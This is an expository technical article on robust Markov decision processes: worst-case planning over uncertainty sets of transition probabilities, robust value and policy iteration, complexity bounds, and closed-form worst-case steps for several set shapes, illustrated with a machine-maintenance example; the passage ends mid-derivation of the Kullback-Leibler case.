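# Robust Markov decision processes: planning and learning against the worst model in an uncertainty set

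## Markov decision processes and the problem of a wrong model

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting in stages, where each action brings an immediate reward and influences, partly by chance, the next situation. The model comes from the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, where managing an inventory was the usual example. It now underlies most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Computing the best course of action requires the probability of every possible next situation, called a transition probability. These probabilities have to be estimated, usually from limited data, and the estimates are somewhat wrong. A robust Markov decision process therefore starts from a set of transition probabilities that might be the true ones, and its solution is the course of action with the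 highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

### The ordinary model

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In state $s$ the decision maker takes an action $a$ and collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The table $P$ of these probabilities is called the transition kernel. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Some authors let the reward depend on $s'$ as well. With a known kernel this makes no difference, because the reward can be replaced by its average over next states. Grand-Clément (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this replacement is not valid in general when the kernel is uncertain.

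A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ denotes the probability with which it picks $a$ in $s$; more elaborate policies may use the whole history. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by a factor $\gamma^t$. (One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops at any given step and pays nothing afterwards.) A policy and a kernel together determine the expected return

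$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The value function $v^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the same expectation for a process that starts in state $s$. For a stationary policy it satisfies one linear equation per state, because the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

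Replacing the average over actions by a maximum gives the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who also coined the term "dynamic programming" for this way of solving problems backwards from the future:

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

This equation has exactly one solution. A policy that takes a maximizing action in every state is optimal from every starting state, so the decision maker needs neither memory nor randomization. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $v$ converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

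A small machine makes a convenient example to carry along. It is either working (W) or broken (B). A broken machine earns 0 and returns to W for certain at the next step. A working machine can run fast, which earns 10 and breaks it with probability 0.2, or slow, which earns 8.5 and breaks it with probability 0.05. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the operator always uses the same action, with reward $r$ and breakdown probability $p$. Then $v(B)=0.9\,v(W)$, and

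$$v(W)=r+0.9\,\big[(1-p)\,v(W)+p\cdot 0.9\,v(W)\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad v(W)=\frac{r}{0.1+0.09\,p}.$$

Running fast is therefore worth 10/0.118 = 84.75, and running slow is worth 8.5/0.1045 = 81.34. Running slow for one step and fast from then on gives 84.39, a little less than running fast throughout, so always running fast satisfies the Bellman equation. With these numbers, the operator should run the machine fast.

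### How a good policy for the estimate fails on the real system

The natural approach is to count observed transitions, treat the resulting frequencies $\hat P$ as the true kernel and solve the Bellman equation. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this as current practice and warned that ignoring the estimation errors can seriously degrade performance. For a stationary policy, the linear equations above have the solution $v=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ are the state-to-state probabilities and the rewards under the policy. The matrix inverse adds up the effects of an error in the kernel over the whole future.

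In the machine example, a small error in the estimated breakdown probability for fast can reverse the ranking of the two actions. If the probability for slow stays at its estimate of 0.05, slow becomes the better action once the probability for fast exceeds 0.255. An operator who had seen ten breakdowns in fifty fast runs would estimate 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.057, so the threshold lies within one standard error of the estimate.

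Even for a fixed policy, the estimated value can be biased. Mannor, Simester and colleagues, in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, analysed the bias and variance that come from using an empirical model in place of the true one. A later version of the work, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, checked closed-form approximations for both against a large database of a mail-order catalogue firm's mailings and sales. Bias can arise even when the estimated probabilities are right on average. Suppose the machine's true breakdown probability for fast is 0.2 and the data yield an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance. The two estimated values, 91.74 and 78.74, average 85.24, half a point above the true value. Optimization adds to this overestimate, because an action that was lucky in the data looks better than it is and so is more likely to be chosen.

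How bad can the damage get? Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out an upper limit. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and $\bar R$ and that every estimated next-state distribution is within total variation distance $k$ of the true one, meaning that the estimate misplaces at most a fraction $k$ of the probability. The loss $L$ is the best achievable value on the true kernel minus the value, on that same kernel, of the policy computed from the estimate. Their bound for the discounted infinite horizon is

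$$L\;\le\;\frac{2\bar R\,\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-k))}\;\le\;\frac{2\bar R\,\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof works backwards in time. At each step, the misplaced fraction $k$ may land on the most valuable next state, while the remaining $1-k$ carries the error accumulated over later steps. The horizon therefore enters twice, because a single state can be worth as much as $\bar R/(1-\gamma)$ and because the error recurs at every step.

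With the machine's figures, $\bar R=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can earn more than 100, and an error of one percentage point ($k=0.01$) allows a loss of up to 16.5. For $k=0.2$, the size of the error if running fast really breaks the machine with probability 0.4, the bound is 128.6, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible return. The actual loss is much smaller. If the true breakdown probabilities are 0.4 for fast and 0.1 for slow, an operator who runs the machine fast earns 4.45 less than the best policy would. The loss is small because a breakdown stops production for only one step, after which the machine runs as before. Mastin and Jaillet's example of a process that attains their bound, which they give for a finite horizon without discounting, has a single decision at the start that commits the system to a path with a large expected reward or to one with almost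 none. Estimation errors probably matter most when a bad decision is hard to reverse.

### The robust objective

Instead of betting on $\hat P$, one can write down a set $\mathcal U$ of kernels that are plausible in view of the data. This is the uncertainty set (some papers call it an ambiguity set), and the single best estimate around which one usually builds it is the nominal model. A simple version allows each entry of the kernel to differ from its estimate by at most $\epsilon$; the number $\epsilon$ is then the radius of the set, and one can make it smaller for transitions with more observations behind them. The robust problem is

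$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;R(\pi,P).$$

For each policy, the inner minimum is its robust value, the lowest expected return over the set. A kernel that attains this minimum is a worst-case kernel. Grand-Clément proves that a worst-case kernel exists whenever the set is compact. Because kernels are bounded, the set is compact if it includes its boundary. Grand-Clément also proves that an optimal policy always exists, though it may depend on the whole history.

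The minimization is often described as the move of an adversary, or Nature, who sees the policy and then picks the member of the uncertainty set that hurts it most. This description does not imply that the environment is hostile. The policy may react to events as they unfold, but the adversary must pick one kernel at the outset and keep it. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call this the stationary model and compare it with a time-varying model, in which Nature may choose again at every step. They consider the stationary model easier to fit to data and the time-varying model easier to solve.

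Now suppose the operator's data cannot rule out breakdown probabilities as high as 0.4 for fast and 0.1 for slow. The formula for $v(W)$ falls as $p$ rises, so the adversary chooses the upper limit in both cases.

| Action | Reward in W | Estimated breakdown probability | Value on the estimate | Highest plausible breakdown probability | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 84.75 | 0.4 | 73.53 |
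| Slow | 8.5 | 0.05 | 81.34 | 0.1 | 77.98 |

The robust choice is to run slow. Mixing the two speeds does not help, because if the operator runs fast with probability $x$, the guarantee is $(8.5+1.5x)/(0.109+0.027x)$, which falls steadily from 77.98 to 73.53 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If the estimates were right, however, slow earns 3.41 less than fast.

If the true kernel belongs to the set, the return on it cannot be lower than the minimum over the set, so that minimum is a guarantee. When the set is built from random data, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. It applies only to the average return. Even a machine that matches the estimates exactly can break down several times in a row, and a particular run may earn far less than 77.98.

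The machine example was easy because the adversary's choice was obvious. In general, the adversary minimizes over whole transition kernels, and the step-by-step logic of the Bellman equation still holds only for suitable uncertainty sets. The most important of these are rectangular sets, in which the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states.

### Where the idea came from

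Work on unknown transition probabilities is nearly as old as the field. Silver studied them in his 1963 MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. The max-min problem dates at least from Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, which treated the decision as a game and solved it by adapting policy iteration, a method that improves a policy repeatedly until no change helps. Satia and Lave also solved the opposite, max-max game, in which the unknown probabilities turn out as favourably as possible. They also considered a Bayesian alternative that averages over the kernels using a prior distribution, with the two game solutions as lower and upper bounds on what the decision maker could expect. Nilim and El Ghaoui later objected that the Bayesian approach requires a complete prior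 over the transition matrix, which people seldom have.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib (1994) described the possible next-state distributions for each state and action by a finite list of linear inequalities. Statistical confidence limits fit this form, as do verbal judgements such as "a breakdown is at least twice as likely as not". *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) treats the simplest special case, in which every transition probability and every reward has a lower and an upper limit. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), assigns each state an interval of values instead of a single number and gives a form of value iteration for pessimistic and optimistic criteria. For a fixed discount factor, the number of iterations grows only polynomially with the size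 of the problem. Someone who merges similar states to shrink a model can also use the intervals to cover the differences among those states.

The modern theory starts with two independent journal articles published in 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Iyengar criticized earlier work for not explaining how to construct the uncertainty set, and for robust problems that took at least an order of magnitude more computation to solve than ordinary dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that interval limits in particular can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. Both articles build the set from statistical confidence regions and show that the robust problem then takes only slightly more computation to solve than the ordinary one.

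According to Iyengar, an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a robust version of the Bellman equation without showing that its solution was the robust value. He wrote that the report also missed the role of rectangularity, a condition he had taken from economists' work on decisions under ambiguity. Nilim and El Ghaoui's conference paper states the missing result as a theorem and refers to a longer report for the proof. The journal version, El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005), adds a path-planning example in which the robust route had a much shorter worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal one. A robust policy always does at least as well as the ordinary one on that measure when the uncertainty set is the one it was built for, so the more interesting finding is that a crude guess at the level of uncertainty was good enough.

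### What the model takes for granted

The minimum ranges over probabilities and, in some versions, over rewards. Everything else, including the states and actions, is fixed before the optimization begins. Suppose running the machine fast can also start a fire that destroys the workshop. If the model has only the states W and B, no interval for the breakdown probability, however wide, can represent the fire. Similarly, an operator may be able to inspect the machine before each run, or test it for a week to narrow the limits, but a policy can include these options only if the model lists them as actions.

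The uncertainty set is also an input, and it can be wrong. The operator's guarantee of 77.98 assumes that slow breaks the machine with probability at most 0.1. If the true probability is 0.3, the robust choice earns 66.93. The max-min calculation would not reveal this mistake because it covers only models in the set.

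## Robust value iteration and policy iteration, and how long they take

Suppose the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the next-state distribution separately for every state and action. The best guaranteed values then satisfy a Bellman equation with a worst case inside it. Its right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator $T$,

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

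where $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. Like the ordinary operator, $T$ shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$ or better, so it has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, the optimal robust value. An s-rectangular set may link the adversary's choices for the actions within one state. For such sets the operator takes a maximum over randomized actions and a single joint minimum per state, and it still has one fixed point. The price of each worst-case minimization depends on the shape of the set, which the next section takes up. The running time also depends on how many rounds of these minimizations a method needs.

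### Robust value iteration

The simplest method starts from any guess $v^0$ and applies the operator repeatedly, $v^{t+1}=Tv^t$. After $t$ sweeps the largest error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial one. Since $v^*$ is unknown, the method needs a stopping rule that depends only on what it has computed. Grand-Clément gives one: if a further sweep changes no entry of $v^t$ by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, then $v^t$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$. The greedy policy, which takes a maximizing action for $v^t$ in every state, then has a robust value within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. The test succeeds after at most

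$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\|v^1-v^0\|_\infty}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1$$

sweeps, where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry.

In the machine example, the worst breakdown probabilities are 0.4 for fast and 0.1 for slow. Starting from zero, the sweeps run as follows.

| Sweep | Fast in W | Slow in W | New value of W | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | 0 |
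| 2 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 22.20 | 22.76 | 22.76 | 14.94 |
| Limit | 77.38 | 77.98 | 77.98 | 70.18 |

The first sweep covers only one step, so fast is better because its reward is higher. From the second sweep on, a breakdown lowers future value, and slow is always better. The policy is therefore right after two sweeps, but the values take much longer to settle. For $\epsilon=0.01$ the test first succeeds for $v^{85}$, while the bound is 93 sweeps. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 more sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 229 at $\gamma=0.99$.

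### Robust policy iteration

Each round of policy iteration has an evaluation step, which computes the robust value $v^\pi$ of the current policy $\pi$, and an improvement step, which picks, in every state, an action that attains the maximum in $Tv^\pi$. The method stops when the policy no longer changes. The improved policy $\pi'$ satisfies $v^{\pi}\le Tv^{\pi}\le v^{\pi'}\le v^*$, so no round lowers the robust value in any state.

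Evaluating a policy in the ordinary model means solving a system of linear equations. In the robust model the adversary reacts to the policy, so evaluation is itself a decision problem. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write this problem as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the decision maker. In each state, the adversary's action is to choose next-state distributions from the uncertainty set, and its reward is the operator's reward with the sign reversed. The optimal value of this process is $-v^\pi$. The process has infinitely many actions, but its model is known, so any standard method for ordinary processes applies.

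When linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, a single linear program can also compute the robust value of a fixed policy $\pi$. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) look for the largest vector $v$ with $v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,p\cdot v$ for every state $s$ and every possible distribution $p$. They use linear programming duality to replace this infinite list of constraints with a short finite one.

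Policy iteration on the machine starts with the policy of running fast, which has value 73.53 in W and 66.18 in B. Running slow once and fast afterwards would guarantee 74.01, so the policy switches to slow. The last row of the sweep table shows that switching back to fast would not improve on this, so the method stops after two evaluations.

An evaluation takes far more work than a sweep, so comparing two evaluations with 85 sweeps is not quite fair. Suilen and Pérez timed both methods at $\gamma=0.9$ on robust processes that they built to measure how differently two states of a small grid game behave. With 625 states, policy iteration took 15 seconds on average and value iteration took 333; with 10,000 states, the times were 392 and 5,298 seconds. Policy iteration needed six to eight rounds, and value iteration needed 143 sweeps. With 160,000 states, value iteration reached the two-hour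 limit, and policy iteration ran out of memory in its first evaluation because it solves one large linear program where value iteration solves many small ones.

### Cutting the evaluation short

Letting the two players take turns, each improving once against the other's current choice, can save work, but it can also cycle forever. Suppose an operator must order a part from one of two suppliers, exactly one of which will fail to deliver, and the operator cannot tell from the data which one. Against any one kernel, the best policy orders from the supplier that delivers. The adversary replies with the kernel in which that supplier fails, the operator switches, and the two repeat this forever. They never reach the policy of ordering from each supplier with probability one half, which guarantees a delivery with probability one half.

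The operator's step raises the value and the adversary's step lowers it, so the value doesn't move steadily in one direction. Full evaluation avoids this problem because it compares policies only by their robust values. Ho and colleagues cite Condon's 1993 work, which showed that several natural variants loop forever on some inputs, including some that improve the policy with the ordinary Bellman operator instead of the robust one. The convergence claims for early shortcuts, including one by Satia and Lave, are in doubt for related reasons.

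Partial policy iteration, the method of Ho and colleagues, keeps the robust operator in the improvement step but evaluates each policy only roughly. In round $k$ it solves the adversary's process until the result $v_k$ satisfies

$$\|T_{\pi_k}v_k-v_k\|_\infty\le(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $T_{\pi_k}$ is the robust operator with the policy held at $\pi_k$. This puts $v_k$ within $\epsilon_k$ of the true robust value. The whole method stops once $\|Tv_k-v_k\|_\infty<(1-\gamma)\delta/2$, which guarantees a policy within $\delta$ of the best. The tolerances must shrink faster than the discount factor, with $\epsilon_{k+1}\le\gamma^c\epsilon_k$ for some $c>1$, and then

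$$\|v^*-v^{\pi_{k+1}}\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\left(\|v^*-v^{\pi_1}\|_\infty+\frac{2\epsilon_1}{(1-\gamma^{c-1})(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

Early policies are usually poor, so evaluating them precisely would waste computation. But the guarantee for the early rounds is weak. With $\gamma=0.9$, $c=2$ and a first tolerance of 1, the second term in the bracket is 200, while no policy for the machine can earn more than 100. A policy can even be worse than the one before it.

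Partial policy iteration also covers s-rectangular sets. An earlier scheme by Kaufman and Schaefer, also proven to converge, handled only sa-rectangular sets and had to use value iteration for its evaluations. In the experiments of Ho and colleagues, partial policy iteration was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration. Their largest speed-ups overstate the gain from the looser evaluation alone, because they combine partial policy iteration with a faster worst-case step and are measured against value iteration that calls a commercial linear programming solver.

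### Exact answers

Value iteration approaches $v^*$ but generally does not reach it. An approximation is enough for most practical purposes, but an error of 0.01 is large if the optimal value is 0.001, and the number of sweeps grows with the number of digits wanted. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities and rewards have. In 2005 Ye found such algorithms for ordinary processes with a fixed discount factor, and in 2011 showed that policy iteration is one of them. The robust case stayed open until Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) settled it for $L_\infty$ balls, which limit the deviation of each probability, in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*.

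Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) proved a much stronger bound on the number of rounds in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*. For any compact sa-rectangular uncertainty set, policy iteration with $n$ states and $m$ actions stops after on the order of $nm\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$ rounds. The bound assumes a solver for the fixed-policy problem, which each round calls twice, once to evaluate the policy and once to improve it.

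The proof adapts Ye's argument for ordinary processes, and *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives a short version. For each state and action, let the gap be the loss from taking that action once and then collecting the optimal robust value of the next state, with the adversary choosing the worst distribution for that step. A policy that uses an action with gap $g$ in some state falls short of $v^*$ by at least $g$ in that state. If $G$ is the largest gap among the actions a policy uses, the policy falls short by at most $G/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most $\gamma$. After $k$ rounds with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$, the shortfall is below $G/2$, so no later policy can use the action with gap $G$ in that state. Each such block of rounds therefore permanently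 eliminates at least one suboptimal action in some state, and there are only finitely many to eliminate.

A block lasts 29 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 528 rounds at $\gamma=0.99$. The machine has only one suboptimal action (fast in W), so at $\gamma=0.9$ the bound allows 29 policy changes, although one was enough.

The fixed-policy problem remains, in which the adversary chooses from infinitely many distributions. It can restrict itself to the corners of its set, but there may be exponentially many of these, so eliminating them one by one gives no useful bound. For $L_\infty$ balls and for $L_1$ balls, which limit the sum of all the deviations, Asadi and colleagues instead sort the next states by their optimal value and measure how far the adversary's cumulative probabilities are from the optimal ones. When the adversary runs policy iteration, the discrepancy that matters most at any time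 must halve within a limited number of rounds. In a worst-case distribution for these balls, every probability except at most one equals its nominal value, that value shifted by a fixed amount, 0, or 1. The discrepancies are therefore sums and differences of a short list of input numbers, which have few possible orders of magnitude. This limits the number of halvings, and for a fixed discount factor the total number of rounds is of order $n^3\log^2 n$. Together with the bound for the outer rounds, this makes policy iteration strongly polynomial for both kinds of ball.

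These are worst-case figures. In exact rational arithmetic on problems with up to 256 states, four standard benchmarks needed at most a few dozen outer rounds, several orders of magnitude below the bound. A fifth, designed in the same paper to be slow, needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. The main results use $\gamma=0.5$, a mild setting, though the trends were similar for the other discount factors tested.

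For $L_p$ balls with an integer $p$ above 1, including the Euclidean ball at $p=2$, the outer bound still holds, but solving the fixed-policy problem now involves taking roots, because the worst case depends on a norm of the next-state values. Asadi and colleagues arrange states in three layers so that the value of the first state equals, up to scaling, a sum of roots of chosen integers. Deciding whether the value reaches a threshold is then at least as hard as deciding whether $a_1^{1/p}+\dots+a_n^{1/p}\ge\alpha$ for given integers. For square roots, this question has been open since 1976, and nobody has even shown that it lies in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to verify. The obstacle is the number of digits one may need to separate the sum from the threshold. It doesn't matter if a small error is acceptable, since value iteration works for these sets as well.

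Zhong and Ye extended the strongly polynomial results to interval limits, weighted $L_1$ balls and Wasserstein balls, which measure distance by how much probability must move between states and how far. A strongly polynomial method for every set defined by linear inequalities is probably a long way off. Any linear program reduces to such a robust process, so the method would also solve linear programs in strongly polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a famous open problem.

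An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved by a linear program that minimizes the sum of the values subject to one inequality per state and action. With an adversary, the same construction gives a problem that may not be convex, because $T$ combines a maximum with a minimum. Zhong and Ye instead write an entire run of policy iteration as one linear program, whose optimal solutions give $v^*$ and every optimal stationary policy. For the machine at $\gamma=0.9$, this program contains 88 linked copies of the evaluation problem, whereas policy iteration solved two. The construction matters mainly for theory, since any future advance in linear programming now carries over to these robust processes.

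Problems with s-rectangular sets are harder to solve exactly. Zhong and Ye show that a problem with rational data can have an irrational optimal value and a unique optimal policy with irrational probabilities. Suilen and Pérez show that when linear inequalities describe the set, the threshold question is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Stochastic games and discount factors near 1

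The operator and the adversary are in effect playing a turn-based stochastic game, in which two players with opposite interests each control some of the states. Such a game can be turned into a robust process by keeping the operator's states as they are, with no uncertainty, and giving each of the opponent's states a single action whose uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the opponent's options. This process has the same value as the game. Conversely, a robust process can be turned into a game by having the operator's choice of action lead to an intermediate state, where the adversary picks a corner of the uncertainty set.

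This second conversion can take a lot of computation, again because of the number of corners. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that strategy iteration solves turn-based games in strongly polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. A 2021 paper by Behzadian, Petrik and Ho claimed that this result implies a polynomial bound for $L_\infty$ sets. Asadi and colleagues consider this an oversight, because the game can be exponentially larger than the robust process and the known conversion does not cover the s-rectangular sets that the 2021 paper studied.

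Every polynomial bound so far assumes a fixed discount factor. If the discount factor is part of the input and may be very close to 1, policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds even without uncertainty. Linear programming still solves the ordinary problem in polynomial time, but no polynomial method is known for robust processes. Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold question for sa-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities is in NP, because one can guess a deterministic policy and check it with their linear program. They also show that the question is at least as hard as deciding the winner of a parity game, in which two players move a token around a graph with numbered nodes and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Decades of research have not produced a polynomial algorithm for parity games, and a polynomial exact method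 for robust processes with arbitrary discount factors would provide one.

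## Shapes of uncertainty set and the worst-case step for each

For a given state and action, the worst-case step in the robust Bellman operator finds the next-state distribution $p$ in the uncertainty set that minimizes the expected value $\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')$. Most sets contain all distributions within radius $\rho$ of the nominal distribution $\bar p$. The choice of distance varies between sets and determines which model errors the policy guards against.

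Suppose an action leads to one of three next states, worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal mean is 6.8. The table shows how far the adversary can lower the mean with each shape. The radii measure different things, so the rows do not rank the shapes by how cautious they are.

| Shape | Condition on $p$ | Radius | Worst-case probabilities | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
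| $L_1$ | $\sum\lvert p-\bar p\rvert\le\rho$ | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.8 |
| $L_\infty$ | $\max\lvert p-\bar p\rvert\le\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.8 |
| $L_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum(p-\bar p)^2}\le\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.434, 0.291, 0.275 | 6.09 |
| Chi-square | $\sum(p-\bar p)^2/\bar p\le\rho$ | 0.04 | 0.416, 0.313, 0.271 | 6.04 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $\sum p\log(p/\bar p)\le\rho$ | 0.02 | 0.418, 0.306, 0.276 | 6.02 |
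| Wasserstein | cost of turning $\bar p$ into $p$ at most $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Contamination | $p=(1-\rho)\bar p+\rho q$ for any distribution $q$ | 0.1 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.28 | 6.12 |

### L1 balls and interval limits

The $L_1$ step has a solution that needs only sorting. Since $p$ and $\bar p$ both sum to 1, the probability that the adversary adds to some next states equals the probability it takes from others. Call this amount $m$. The $L_1$ distance counts it twice, so the condition is $m\le\rho/2$. (The amount $m$ is also the total variation distance, so a total variation ball of radius $k$ is an $L_1$ ball of radius $2k$.)

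Added probability does the most harm on the least valuable next state. Removed probability does the most harm if it comes from the most valuable next state, then from the second most valuable once the first has none left, and so on. The adversary can make both choices at once, so together they are optimal. The whole step is therefore:

1. Sort the next states so that $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_n$.
2. Raise the probability of state $n$ from $\bar p_n$ to $\min(1,\bar p_n+\rho/2)$.
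3. Take the same amount from states 1, 2, and so on, without letting any probability fall below zero.

In the example, with radius 0.2 the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which lowers the mean by 1. With radius 1.2 it moves 0.6, taking all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, and the mean falls to 1.2.

Sorting takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations, and the rest takes one pass. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every state-action pair uses the same $v$, so one sort per sweep is enough and the remaining work is comparable to that of an ordinary Bellman update.

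A modeller may also weight the deviations, for instance to allow less error on well-observed transitions. The worst case then depends on both how much each shift of probability lowers the mean and how much of the radius it uses. Ho and colleagues solve this weighted problem with a homotopy method, which starts at radius zero and follows the worst-case mean as the radius grows. The mean is a piecewise linear function of the radius, so the method only has to find the points where the slope changes.

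The worst case is equally simple to compute when each probability has a lower and an upper limit. The adversary first gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability from the least valuable state upwards, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. An $L_\infty$ ball is the special case in which every interval has the same width. In the example with radius 0.1, the lower limits are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst state gets 0.2 of it and the middle state gets 0.1.

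The $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ rows agree because there are only three next states. With ten equally likely next states, an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move half of the probability, because it can raise five entries and lower the other five. An $L_1$ radius of 0.2 still lets it move only 0.1. Interval limits allow every entry to be off by its maximum at once, which sampling error rarely produces.

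### L2 and chi-square balls

For an $L_2$ ball, let $d=p-\bar p$ and let $\mu$ be the plain average of the next-state values, here $16/3$. Because the entries of $d$ sum to zero, subtracting $\mu$ from every value changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{s'} d(s')\,v(s')=\sum_{s'} d(s')\,\big(v(s')-\mu\big)\;\ge\;-\rho\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(v(s')-\mu\big)^2}.$$

The adversary attains this bound by choosing $d$ proportional to $\mu-v$. In the example, the square root is 7.12, so the mean falls by 0.712. The square root makes exact values hard to compute for $L_2$ balls. If the radius is so large that a probability would turn negative, the adversary has to set that probability to zero and solve again for the others.

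*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst-case drop in the mean for every $L_p$ norm as the radius times a number that depends only on $v$. For $L_1$, that number is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. For $L_\infty$, it is the sum of the upper half of the values minus the sum of the lower half, leaving out the middle value if there is an odd number of them. The formulas hold only while no probability turns negative. At $L_1$ radius 1.2, the formula gives a mean of 0.8 instead of the correct 1.2, because it assigns the best state a probability of −0.1.

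If every state and action has the same radius, and the radius is small enough for the formulas to hold, the adversary takes the same amount off every action's value, so the guarantee goes down but the best policy doesn't change. On the machine from the first section, running fast stays best at every common $L_1$ radius. The operator switched to slow there because the data left more room for error about fast (0.2) than about slow (0.05). Norm balls therefore change the policy mainly when the radii differ between actions.

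A chi-square ball behaves differently. It divides each squared deviation by the nominal probability, so the same error counts for more on a rare next state than on a common one. This fits data, since the standard error of an observed frequency is also smaller for rare events. The same inequality, now weighted by $\bar p$, gives a worst-case mean of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[v]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}(v)}.$$

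In the example the variance is 14.56, so the standard deviation is 3.816 and the worst-case expected value is $6.8-0.2\times3.816=6.04$. If the formula would make a probability negative, it still works once one caps the values at the cutoff that gives the highest result.

Because the drop depends on the variance of the outcome, a common radius now penalizes risky actions more. Running the machine fast has a more variable outcome than running it slow, so the operator should run it slow once the common chi-square radius exceeds about 0.15.

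### Kullback-Leibler balls

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}$, is zero if $p=\bar p$ and positive otherwise. The worst case over a KL ball has no simple closed form, but finding it reduces to a search over one number.

Let the adversary pay a price $\lambda>0$ per unit of divergence, and consider

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)-\rho\big].$$

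For any $p$ inside the ball the bracket is zero or negative, so this expression is at most the mean. Its minimum over all distributions is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case mean. To find that minimum, define

$$q_\lambda(s')=\frac{\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $v(s')=\lambda\log\frac{\bar p(s')}{q_\lambda(s')}-\lambda\log Z(\lambda)$. Substituting this for $v$, the terms in $\log\bar p$ cancel:

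$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\lambda)-\lambda\log Z(\lambda).$$

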